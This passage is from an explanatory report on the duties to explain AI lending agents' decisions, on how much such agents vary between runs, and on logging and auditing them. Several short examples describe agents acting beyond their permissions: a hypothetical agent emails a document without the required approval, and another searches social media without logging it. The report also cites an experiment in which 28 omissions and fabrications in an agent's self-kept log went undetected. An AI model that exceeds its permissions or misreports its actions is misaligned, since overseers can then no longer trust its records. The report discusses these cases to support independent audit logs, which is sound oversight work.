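A lender can combine the Colorado disclosure with its federal notice, as long as the combined document meets both laws' requirements. The deadlines are compatible because the federal 30 days begin when the application is complete, and Colorado's begin when the lender makes its decision.

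### The Canadian guideline

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions supervises federally regulated banks and insurers. Its final Guideline E-23 on model risk management, published in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and counts AI methods as models. The regulator expects each institution to keep an inventory of its models, rate their risks, and review and monitor them from design to retirement, with closer scrutiny of riskier models.

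The guideline gives a refused applicant no right to reasons. It affects an agent earlier, when the bank rates the lending model's risk, because the bank can hardly do that without finding out that the model may approve a file on one run and refuse it on another. An American lender could meet its duty to each applicant by sending individual notices and never discover this inconsistency.

### The duties compared

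| Law or guideline | Who must explain | To whom | When | Content | Rationale written at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | Lender | Applicant | Within 30 days of a complete application | Specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to them | Useful |
| California rules | Covered business | Consumer | Before use, and on request | How the system works; later, its output and how the business used it | Useful |
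| Colorado law | Deployer | Consumer | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | The decision, the system's role, the person's rights | Useful |
| Canadian guideline | Bank or insurer | Regulator | Throughout the model's life | Risk rating, reviews and monitoring | Largely irrelevant |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller | Person who asks | On request | Procedure and principles actually applied | Useful |
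| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person who asks | After the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Useful |

None of these requires the agent to write a rationale while it decides. A rationale is still useful under most of them because it preserves the reasons the agent gave during the run that produced the decision.

### Which reasons may the notice list?

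In the invented loan case, the agent cited existing debt in the run that decided the application. In 20 later runs, it cited debt in nine refusals and a short job history in five. If the applicant lives in the United States, the notice should list existing debt if debt actually led to the refusal. The agent's own statement can't prove that it did.

The notice should not list job history merely because five other runs cited it, even though the commentary leaves room for up to four reasons. Those runs did not decide the application, so their reasons are not factors "actually considered" in this applicant's case. Job history belongs in the notice only if the deciding run also relied on it. For example, if the trace shows that the agent checked the applicant's employment and treated the result as a serious weakness before writing a letter that mentioned only debt, it would be an error to leave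 job history out.

The opposite view is that the lender, rather than the single run, made the decision, and that the lender's system weighs both debt and job history. The notice's educational purpose supports this view, because an applicant who is told only about debt gets incomplete advice. The commentary's wording still favours the single run, and the lender can serve the educational purpose without stretching that wording by adding, separately from the reasons, that the agent sometimes refuses the same file over job history. Colorado's August draft expressly allowed deployers to volunteer statistics about a system's outputs, although its example compared one consumer with others. Neither ECOA nor the Colorado statute expressly requires such a disclosure, and a lender may hesitate to tell a refused applicant that the agent approved the loan in six of 20 runs.

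A lender that kept no trace or rationale is in a worse position. Suppose it ran the agent again until it got a refusal, then copied that refusal's reason into the notice. On these figures, it would cite job history about 36% of the time (5 in 14) for a refusal that rested on debt.

The answer changes if the lender runs the agent 20 times before deciding and refuses because most of the runs ended in refusal. All 20 runs would then be part of the decision, and there would be a reasonable case for listing job history in the notice.

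## Measuring how much an agent's decisions vary between runs

The 20 repeat runs in the loan case gave 14 refusals and 6 approvals. The lender needs to know what caused the split, and how precisely 20 runs can measure it, before it can tell an applicant or a court anything about it.

### Why the same file produces different runs

Most of the variation starts with sampling. At each point in a text, a language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls the draw:

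pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ its probability. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest score takes all the probability. Suppose every run reaches the last step with the same text, and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.7 and "approve" 0.3 at temperature 1. The agent will then refuse in about 14 of 20 runs at temperature 1, and in all 20 at temperature zero.

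Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, measured this effect with a small model and 32 constructed financial cases, including credit applications. At temperature zero, each case got the same verdict in all five runs. When Han set neither the temperature nor the seed (the number that starts the random draws), the most common verdict made up 83% of runs on average with one agent and 74% with a chain of ten. A lender that rents its model may not be able to set the temperature to zero. Han found that Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that do so, and OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists the temperature setting as unsupported from Claude Opus 4.7 onward.

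Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, so an applicant's result can depend on how busy the server was.

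The company asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers made the order of the additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The experiment measured differences in wording, and both versions of the birthplace are correct, so it doesn't show how often rounding would reverse a decision.

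The fix reduces speed. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement. Later estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that the method could cut a server's output by up to 74%. Their alternative, which pads batches to a fixed size, was 15% to 324% faster than that method. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% extra delay for its own deterministic system. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that a single request that needs determinism can slow every other request in its batch, and suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is still used mostly for debugging and verification.

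A lender that runs an open model on its own machines can use a deterministic mode such as the one in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). It would still have to keep the machines and software unchanged. Zhao and colleagues exclude other hardware, software versions and number formats from their guarantee. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) confirms that outputs at temperature zero vary with the type and number of chips, although calculating with more digits removes nearly all the variation.

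Decisions can also change when a provider replaces the model. Han ran the 32 cases three times on each of four Claude Opus releases spanning 185 days. The second release reproduced the first one's usual verdict in every case, but the match later fell to 29 of 32. Every changed verdict was more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy". Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so a lender could not set aside a fixed list of sensitive cases.

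The tools an agent uses can also add variation. A credit bureau may update its record between two runs, or a search may return the same documents in a different order. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, had to fix the order of passages from company filings to get repeatable answers, because setting the temperature to zero had not been enough.

The chance that two runs will differ grows with each step. If two runs that have matched so far have a 95% chance of matching at the next step, they have only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of still matching after ten. Yagubyan found that 60% of first differences between runs arose in the first two steps. In the loan case, the agent chooses between looking up debts and looking up employment during those steps. Later steps can also cancel out a difference. In one of Han's tests, the traces differed in all 32 cases, but the verdicts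 differed in only 25.

### Putting a number on the variation

The most familiar measure is the share of runs that reached the majority decision, here 14 of 20, or 70%. With only two possible decisions, this share can't fall below 50%, so 70% sounds more stable than it is. The chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree is easier to interpret. The 20 runs form 190 pairs, and 14 × 6 = 84 of them (44%) contain one refusal and one approval, compared with about 50% if each decision were made by flipping a coin.

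Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The result is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. The formula gives the loan file a score of 0.16 when applied to refusals instead of successes.

| Measure | Calculation | Loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Majority share | Largest group ÷ all runs | 14/20 = 70% |
| Chance that two runs disagree | Disagreeing pairs ÷ all pairs | 84/190 = 44% |
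| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)² | 0.16 |
| Chance that three runs all agree | p³ + (1 − p)³ | 37% |
| Chance that eight runs all agree | p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸ | 6% |

Where a task has a correct answer, researchers also report how often an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) cites a 2024 customer-service test in which the model GPT-4o passed 60% of tasks on one attempt but only 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. If it had had an independent 60% chance of passing on every attempt at every task, it would have passed fewer than 2% of tasks all eight times. GPT-4o must therefore have passed some tasks reliably and others almost never. A loan application often has no agreed correct answer, so the lender can only measure how often all runs agree.

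How often all runs agree depends heavily on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reaches one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs of this agent will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A supplier's claim that its agent is "95% consistent" therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the number of runs.

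The lender must also allow for chance in its own sample. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with n the number of runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 14 refusals in 20 runs it stretches from about 48% to 85%. The true refusal rate could thus be well above 70%, or the agent could be as likely to approve this file as to refuse it. With 140 refusals in 200 runs, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%. Five refusals in five runs would look unanimous but would still be compatible with a refusal rate of 57%. The calculation assumes independent runs of an unchanged agent, so it doesn't cover next month's model. Repeated runs become more expensive still when an analyst has to repeat them for each changed input.

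Yagubyan compares the steps of two runs by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of tool calls into the other, dividing by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose one run checks credit, debts and employment in that order. A second run that checks employment before debts scores 0.33 against the first, because two entries have to change. A third run that skips the employment check scores 0.67. A harmless change of order can therefore score lower than a missing check, so somebody still has to look at which steps differ.

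### How much agents vary in tests

The results depend strongly on the model and the task. In Han's tests, Claude Opus 5 returned the usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs at its default settings, with extended reasoning switched off. In the other run, it referred a clear credit approval to a human, a defensible choice because the applicant had one past delinquency. By comparison, the verdicts on the invented loan file are unusually divided. However, Han's tests gave the model little opportunity to vary its decisions, and an agent that reasons at length and looks things up has more opportunity to do so.

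Khatchadourian ran such agents 2,957 times on compliance alerts and data errors. On the data errors, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but made the same sequence of tool calls on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, the agent quarantined the record in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. On three compliance cases, another model made identical tool calls in every run but reached different decisions. Some of the agreement may be artificial, because the test program filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer.

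Yagubyan's office agents scored 0.87 for the similarity of their tool sequences and 0.69 for the similarity of the arguments they passed to those tools. Vague requests reduced argument similarity by 28% compared with clear ones, and made more difference than the choice of model. This suggests that the lender might gain more from making its lending rules more precise than from changing its supplier. An instruction to refuse "excessive" debt, for example, leaves the model to set the threshold again in each run.

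Larger models aren't necessarily more consistent. Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models 16 times under each condition. At temperature zero, the two smallest always produced identical text, while a much larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 12.5% of runs (Wilson interval 3.5% to 36%). Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, identical text is a much stricter test than an identical decision. Even 16 matches in 16 runs are also compatible with a true rate of 81%.

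Agents tend to be right more often when their runs are consistent. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches. On questions where a model used at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions cause both errors and variation. Once Mehta allowed for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model made 61% of its errors on questions where its runs were consistent, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that a decision is correct. Han found an extreme case in which a chain of 40 agents made decisions that were easy to repeat because it had stopped distinguishing between cases and escalated all eight money-laundering alerts it received.

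A lender should therefore compare the variation between runs with the variation between applicants. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) does this for loan approvals by separating three sources of variation: the applicant's profile, the wording of the request, and differences between runs when both stay the same. If the third is large, the model has no stable rule for judging applicants that an explanation could describe.

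### Other steps, other reasons or another decision

In the loan case, nine of the refusals cited debt and five cited job history. Sorting the 190 pairs of runs by decision and stated reason gives more information than the refusal rate.

| Two runs compared | Pairs |
|---|---|
| One refusal and one approval | 84 (44%) |
| Two refusals for different stated reasons | 45 (24%) |
| Two refusals for the same stated reason | 46 (24%) |
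| Two approvals | 15 (8%) |

If runs take different steps but reach the same decision for the same reason, the explanation is rarely less accurate. For example, if the agent looks up employment before debts and finds the same facts, the letter explaining the decision is still accurate. The explanation can be wrong if a run skips a check or receives different information. Varying steps are a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to replay the run.

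A change in the decision between runs is more serious, mainly because the file alone no longer justifies the decision. The explanation can still be accurate if the reasons are stable. If all 14 refusals had cited debt, the lender could truthfully write that debt counted against the applicant and that the agent sometimes approves such files anyway. Paying off debt would still be sensible advice for the applicant.

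Variation harms an explanation most when runs reach the same refusal for different reasons. In the loan case, 45 of the 91 possible pairs of refusals (49%) cite different reasons, so the advice an applicant receives depends heavily on which run counted. The disagreement also raises the suspicion that neither stated reason drove the decision. A lender that counted only decisions would miss the problem, because it would record both runs as refusals. Comparing the letters word for word doesn't help, since the wording nearly always differs. Somebody has to sort the reasons into categories, such as those on the sample forms in Regulation B, and check the sorting for errors.

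### Is the variation unfair in itself?

People expect similar cases to be treated alike. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline's agent that approves three of five identical refund requests, and warn that the airline could be legally liable if it refuses one customer a refund it grants another in the same position. The duties to explain in the GDPR, the AI Act and Regulation B don't expressly forbid such inconsistent decisions. American courts can set aside a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary" or "capricious", but that standard doesn't apply to private lenders. Discrimination law would matter if the files whose outcomes vary between runs belonged disproportionately to one protected group, which a lender could check by comparing how often runs disagree for each group.

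Moral intuitions about chance are inconsistent. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) discusses an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork in which a court has ten people to sentence and five prison places. Choosing the five by lot seems unacceptable, yet people accept a random order of hearings in which the first five go to prison and the rest go free because the prison is full. An agent's variation resembles the order of hearings, since nobody draws lots but the result may depend on how many other people were using the server. This resemblance may explain why the variation provokes less outrage than a lottery, but it doesn't make the variation fairer.

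Some philosophers worry more about the opposite problem, a system that makes the same arbitrary judgment everywhere. Creel and Hellman call such a system an "algorithmic leviathan", as *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) recounts. If three lenders used an agent that always refused a particular file, all three would turn the applicant down. If each lender's agent refused it independently 70% of the time, the chance of three refusals would be 34%. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) is sceptical of the emphasis on passing an initial screening rather than getting the job. That objection is weaker for loans, where the agent's approval is the final outcome.

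*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) goes further and recommends deliberately randomizing outcomes, with odds based on the strength of people's claims. This is a serious argument for lotteries but a poor defence of the lender's agent, because nobody chose the 70% or checked whether applicants with stronger claims get better odds.

People's decisions vary too. The same paper notes that trained judges disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions in similar ones. It doesn't accept this variation as a substitute for deliberate randomisation, because social biases concentrate the bad outcomes on marginalised groups. Because people vary too, variation alone doesn't make an agent worse than the loan officer it replaces. But a lender has less excuse for an agent's variation, because it can have the agent judge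 the same file 20 times with no memory of earlier runs, which it can't do with an officer. It can then find many of the files on which the runs disagree before anyone receives a letter.

If the lender finds such a file, it could withhold the agent's decision. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) proposes something similar for conventional classifiers, an algorithm that abstains when its prediction would be arbitrary. Taking a majority vote would help less. At a refusal rate of 70%, a vote of five runs would still approve the loan about one time in six, and in Mehta's tests, voting among three runs raised accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better. It brought three of the four models to 87% or 88% accuracy, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Three runs are still too few to catch every divided file. On the loan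 file, all three would agree 37% of the time, nearly always on a refusal, and the lender would see no sign that the agent might have approved the loan.

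## Recording a run so that it can be examined later

If a lender doesn't record the run in which its agent refused an applicant, it can't find out later which debt figure the agent had or which lending rules it was following. Running the agent on the file again won't recover that information. From December 2027, the AI Act will require automatic logs for agents of this kind, though it leaves open most of what they must contain.

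### The duties to keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system in use. The listed purposes do not include explaining a decision to the person it affected. The article also sets no minimum contents for a credit agent's logs. It does so only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

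Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the same of deployers. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and be at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions with internal governance duties under EU financial services law keep the logs with the documents that law requires, so a bank's retention period will probably follow that of its other records.

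Six months is a short time to keep a trace when someone may later want an explanation. An applicant refused a loan in January may learn only in August, from a second lender, that their credit record contains a false debt. By then the first lender may have deleted the trace that would show whether its agent relied on that debt.

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU also gave new powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's office for enforcing parts of the Act. Under Article 75a(6), it can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance. Ignoring such an order can lead to a fine. A complaint from an applicant can prompt the AI Office to act, but the office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so the applicant shouldn't expect to receive the explanation.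 The AI Office has five years from an infringement to use its powers, but the minimum period for keeping logs is six months, and an order can't recover a trace that the company has already deleted.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12, automatic logging | Provider | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
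| Article 19, keeping logs | Provider | High-risk systems | Same dates |
| Article 26(6), keeping logs | Deployer | High-risk systems | Same dates |
| Article 75a(6), explanations and retention on order | Provider, and a deployer from the same business | Systems built by the developer of their general-purpose model, and systems in very large online platforms or search engines | 2 August 2026, the Act's general date |

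The AI Office will rarely have power over the lender. If the lender builds its agent on another company's model, a national authority remains the supervisor because the model and the system have different developers. If the lender buys a finished agent from the company that developed the model, the AI Office supervises that company but not the lender. The rules also exclude some systems that financial institutions provide and several other groups, such as systems for critical infrastructure.

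Until December 2027, the lender's main reason to record runs is its GDPR duty to explain the procedure "actually applied".

### What the trace has to hold

Many companies that use AI services record only the input and output. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), lists what they often leave out, including the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the configuration, each of which is needed to answer a different question about the run.

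| Item in the trace | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Has the supplier replaced the model that made this decision? |
| Full prompt, including the lending rules | Which rules did the agent have, and in what wording? |
| Sampling settings | How much room did the settings leave for chance? |
| Retrieved documents as they were | Did the agent read the old payslip or the corrected one? |
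| Tool calls and their results | Did a false debt figure come from the credit bureau or from the model's own addition? |
| Permissions | Was the agent allowed to open the records it opened? |
| Human interventions | Did a loan officer change or approve anything before the refusal? |
| Final action | Did the letter match the decision in the lender's system? |

The trace should also include the text the model wrote along the way, such as its plan, and any rationale it gave.

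A record of a tool call is of little use without the call's arguments. If the log shows only "credit search", nobody can discover that the agent searched for another person with the same name. A link to a payslip is also not enough, because the file may have been changed or replaced since the decision. The lender can store a copy of the file or a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. A hash is smaller and reveals less than a copy, but it can only confirm that a copy is genuine, not recover the payslip if every copy is lost.

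A record of human approval can make an action look authorised when it was not. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For emails with attachments, the firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand through a separate authorisation server. The agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's log shows that an employee's account confirmed the email in the chat window, but the authorisation server's complete log contains no approval, so the email broke the policy.

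A loan officer's click in the agent's window is equally weak evidence. An approval that the officer enters in a separate case system is better, because the agent can't create that entry. Neither record shows whether the officer read the file, which matters because a refusal that an officer approves without real review may still count as fully automated.

### Reconstructing a run and replaying it

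Reconstructing a run means reading its trace in order and working out what the agent received and did at each step. Replaying it means executing the run again to see whether the same steps and decision result, which requires more information and more control over the system. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2026 by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends making decisions repeatable. An organisation would record the inputs, the data passed between intermediate steps and the settings that control randomness, such as the seed and the temperature, and then feed these values back into the agent.

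AEPD argues that unrepeatable behaviour arises where organisations don't control the model, data sources, services, versions and memory, and isn't inherent in agents. This is right in principle, since Thinking Machines Lab was able to produce identical texts. But a lender that rents its model doesn't control the supplier's servers or when the supplier withdraws a version.

A replay can also go wrong if the agent's tools are still connected. The agent may search the live credit record and find that the bureau has since removed the false debt, or it may send the applicant a second refusal letter. The lender therefore has to disconnect the tools and supply the recorded results instead. This works only while the agent makes the same requests as before. If it asks for a bank statement that it never opened in the original run, the trace contains no result to supply.

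Even a technically successful replay is weak evidence about a non-deterministic agent. In the 20 repeat runs on the invented loan file, the agent refused and cited debt nine times. If those rates hold, 55% of replays will end in approval or cite job history, even if the record of the original run is accurate. A matching replay also proves little, because the agent would refuse and cite debt in 45% of runs even if somebody had tampered with an unrelated part of the trace.

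The record alone can answer many questions. If the trace shows that the agent counted a repaid loan towards the total debt, the lender knows that the figure was false, even if a replay turns out differently. But the record can't establish whether the agent would have refused the application without that figure, which takes an experiment with changed inputs.

Replay is more useful for testing the agent than for checking one record. The AEPD recommends "golden testing", in which an organisation keeps a fixed set of cases with reference results and runs them again when a component changes. For an agent whose decisions vary, the reference result has to be a rate of refusal, because a single changed decision may be due to chance.

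### Showing that nobody changed the log

In a dispute, a lender has a motive to improve its own log. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is the hash function. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, uses the standard function SHA-256. To check the chain, its software goes through the entries in order and reports a failure at the first hash that doesn't match.

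A toy version starts with the value 5. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry as a number, and keeps the last two digits of the result.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Debt of €18,000, entered as 18 | 7 × 5 + 18 = 53 | 53 |
| 14 months in current job, entered as 14 | 7 × 53 + 14 = 385 | 85 |
| Refusal, entered as 1 | 7 × 85 + 1 = 596 | 96 |

Suppose an employee later changes the debt to 12. The first hash should now be 47, but the log still has 53, so the check fails. The employee could recalculate the whole chain, which would give 47, 43 and 02. But if an outside auditor had noted the final hash of 96 on the day of the refusal, the auditor could see that the final hash had changed. With the toy function, the employee could change the debt from 18 to 118 without detection, because both give the same hash. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical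 way to find a second entry with the same hash.

Without the outside copy, someone who controls the log can rewrite the chain from the start, or delete the last entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* guards against deletion with a separate file that holds the chain's length and latest hash. That file sits on the same machine, so a person with full access could change both the file and the log. A lender could send the latest hash to an auditor every day without revealing anything readable about applicants.

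### Actions that never reached the log

A hash chain protects log entries only after the software has written them. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, *Hearsay* (2026), which introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's surrounding software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

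Zhao proves the point about omissions by comparing two possible histories. In the loan case, suppose the lender says that its agent consulted only permitted sources, and the agent's log lists a credit search and an employment check. In the first history, the agent did nothing else. In the second, it also searched the applicant's social media and left this out of the log. The log is identical in both, so any check based only on the log must give the same result. If it confirms the lender's statement, it is wrong in the second history. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because the missing search changes none of the entries they protect.

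A second record can tell the two histories apart if the agent doesn't write it. The lender could route every tool call through a gateway, a program that the agent can't alter or bypass and that keeps its own log. Comparing this log with the agent's would reveal searches that the agent left out and searches that it reported but never made. The credit bureau's record of incoming requests would serve the same purpose for credit searches.

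It takes less evidence to refute such a statement than to confirm it. One authenticated social media search proves the lender wrong, even if half the other records are missing. To confirm the statement, the lender needs records that would have captured every forbidden search. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, Zhao recommends calling the claim undecidable and naming the missing record. If a server lost a day's logs, an auditor should report the loss as a failure in its own right, but shouldn't report that the agent broke a rule that day.

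### Unfinished standards

Standards could fill in what Article 12 leaves open, but the main ones weren't final in September 2026. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) reports that the European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. In September, Zhao found that the international standard was still a final draft and the European one was awaiting approval.

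A third draft, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), deals directly with agents and covers how they identify themselves and obtain permissions. It requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven specified fields. Zhao points out that these include the action the agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. A lender that recorded only the minimum could prove that its agent had made a credit search, but not whose record it had looked up. The draft creates no legal duty, and a lender designing its log now would do better to start from the questions it may have to answer than from the draft's minimum.

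### The lender explains, but others hold the evidence

Piernot observes that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A lender's refusal of a loan may depend on a model from one company, software from another and data from a third, and any of these can change without the lender knowing.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act cover only logs under the control of the provider or the deployer. When a lender builds its agent on a rented model, the lender fills both roles, so the two articles don't oblige the company that supplies the model to keep its own logs of the run.

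Article 25(4) gives the lender in that position some leverage. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But this article, too, applies to credit systems only from December 2027, and it helps only providers. A lender that buys a finished agent is a deployer, so it would have to negotiate access to the traces in its own contract.

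Some suppliers return only a summary of the model's chain of thought. The lender can record the summary but can't check what it leaves out. If the full text mentioned the applicant's postcode and the summary didn't, the lender's trace wouldn't show this. The trace should therefore label the summary as a summary. If the lender runs the scaffolding itself, it can still record the prompt, the tool calls and the results in full, because these pass through its own systems.

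IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that medium-sized companies usually have retention policies, but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A lender can test this by asking an employee to retrieve the full trace of one refusal from five months ago.

### Full traces and data minimisation

A full trace of a loan decision contains the applicant's income, debts and employment history, and perhaps a medical bill that happened to be in a bank statement. The GDPR allows organisations to process only the personal data they need, so a lender can't justify keeping everything for ever just because it might be useful.

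According to AEPD, logs let others audit the agent, and they also deter abuse. But they can be used for excessive surveillance of the people who use the system, leak in a security breach, or end up as training data for a language model. A model that serves several departments is a particular concern, because its log collects prompts about many people from unrelated tasks.

The guidance recommends recording only what traceability and security require, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting expiry dates. It also recommends recording the inputs, intermediate data and random settings needed to repeat a decision, which together amount to nearly a full trace. A lender can follow both recommendations if it chooses carefully where to store the data. AEPD suggests that a shared component such as the language model should log only the origin and type of each request. The contents go into a separate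 log for each activity, which the organisation controls. The lender would then have a full trace of each loan decision and the model supplier would have none, so the supplier couldn't help if the lender's log failed.

Applicants also have rights over the data in the trace, and AEPD expects organisations to design an agent's memory so that people can have data corrected or erased. If an employee overwrites the false debt in the trace with the right figure, the trace will no longer show why the agent went wrong. It is better to correct the credit file and add a dated note to the trace. Removing an entry would break the hash chain, so the lender can keep the personal data in a separate store and put only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the data when the retention period ends, and the chain will still pass its check. The lender should also add a random number to the data before hashing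 it, and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise, someone could work out the applicant's debt by hashing every plausible amount until one matched.

It seems reasonable for the lender to keep the trace of a refused application for as long as the applicant can realistically challenge the refusal, which may be much longer than six months. The lender could delete traces of approved loans sooner, but it would then find it harder to show that it treats similar applicants alike.

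### The agent's own account

Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an agent's own account is of very little use in a dispute. The other side will want to know who authorised the action, within what limits, and what happened, and a chat log with the agent's summary doesn't establish any of these. Neely proposes setting the limits outside the model and having a separate system apply them and record how it did so. In a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow, an agent could process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, and the system stopped a $40 request regardless of the model's reasoning.

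Neely exempts agents that only draft summaries or book meetings, for which such records would be "governance theatre". Neely wants them once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer, so a lending agent clearly needs them. The *Hearsay* experiment supports this view, because the log kept by the agent's own software was the one that missed every omission and fabrication.

The $40 refund is easier to explain than a loan refusal. A fixed limit stopped the refund, so a record of the limit and the request explains the outcome completely. For the loan, a gateway can prove that the credit search returned a debt of €18,000 before the agent refused, but it can't show how much that debt influenced the model's decision. The trace should therefore still include the agent's statement that debt was the reason, as evidence of what the agent wrote, and somebody has to test whether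 the statement is true.

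## Explaining a decision afterwards by changing its inputs

The lender can test whether the €18,000 debt affected the refusal by changing the figure, running the agent again and comparing the decisions. Three well-known methods build on this idea. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, are forms of feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output. The third is the counterfactual explanation, which the Court of Justice suggested might have been enough for CK.

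The inventors of these methods had in mind models that always give the same output for the same input. An agent may not, so the lender has to explain the probability of a refusal,

p(x) = P(refusal | file x),

which the 20 repeat runs put at about 0.70 for the original file.

### LIME: a simple formula around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Even a complicated model may behave simply near one case, and LIME fits a simple formula to its behaviour there.

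In the loan case, the lender would first list the items in the file that a reader would recognise, such as debt, income and job history. It would then make many copies of the file, each with a random selection of items removed, and run the agent several times on each copy. Copies that resemble the original count for more. Finally, the lender would fit a formula that adds a fixed amount to the refusal probability for each item still present. The amount for debt is its estimated influence. In symbols, LIME chooses the formula g that minimises

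Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here f(z) is the model's output for the changed copy z, and z′ lists the items the copy still contains. For an agent, f(z) is the refusal probability p(z). D is the distance between the copy and the original x, σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and Ω penalises formulas with too many items.

LIME can show that an accurate model relies on bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them about atheism. An agent reviewing a loan file could similarly rely on the word "temporary" on an old payslip.

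In one study, explaining a conventional model's decision with 5,000 changed copies of the input took less than three seconds. An agent that needs a minute per run would take about 83 hours to run once on each copy, one after another.

### Shapley values: dividing the refusal between debt and job history

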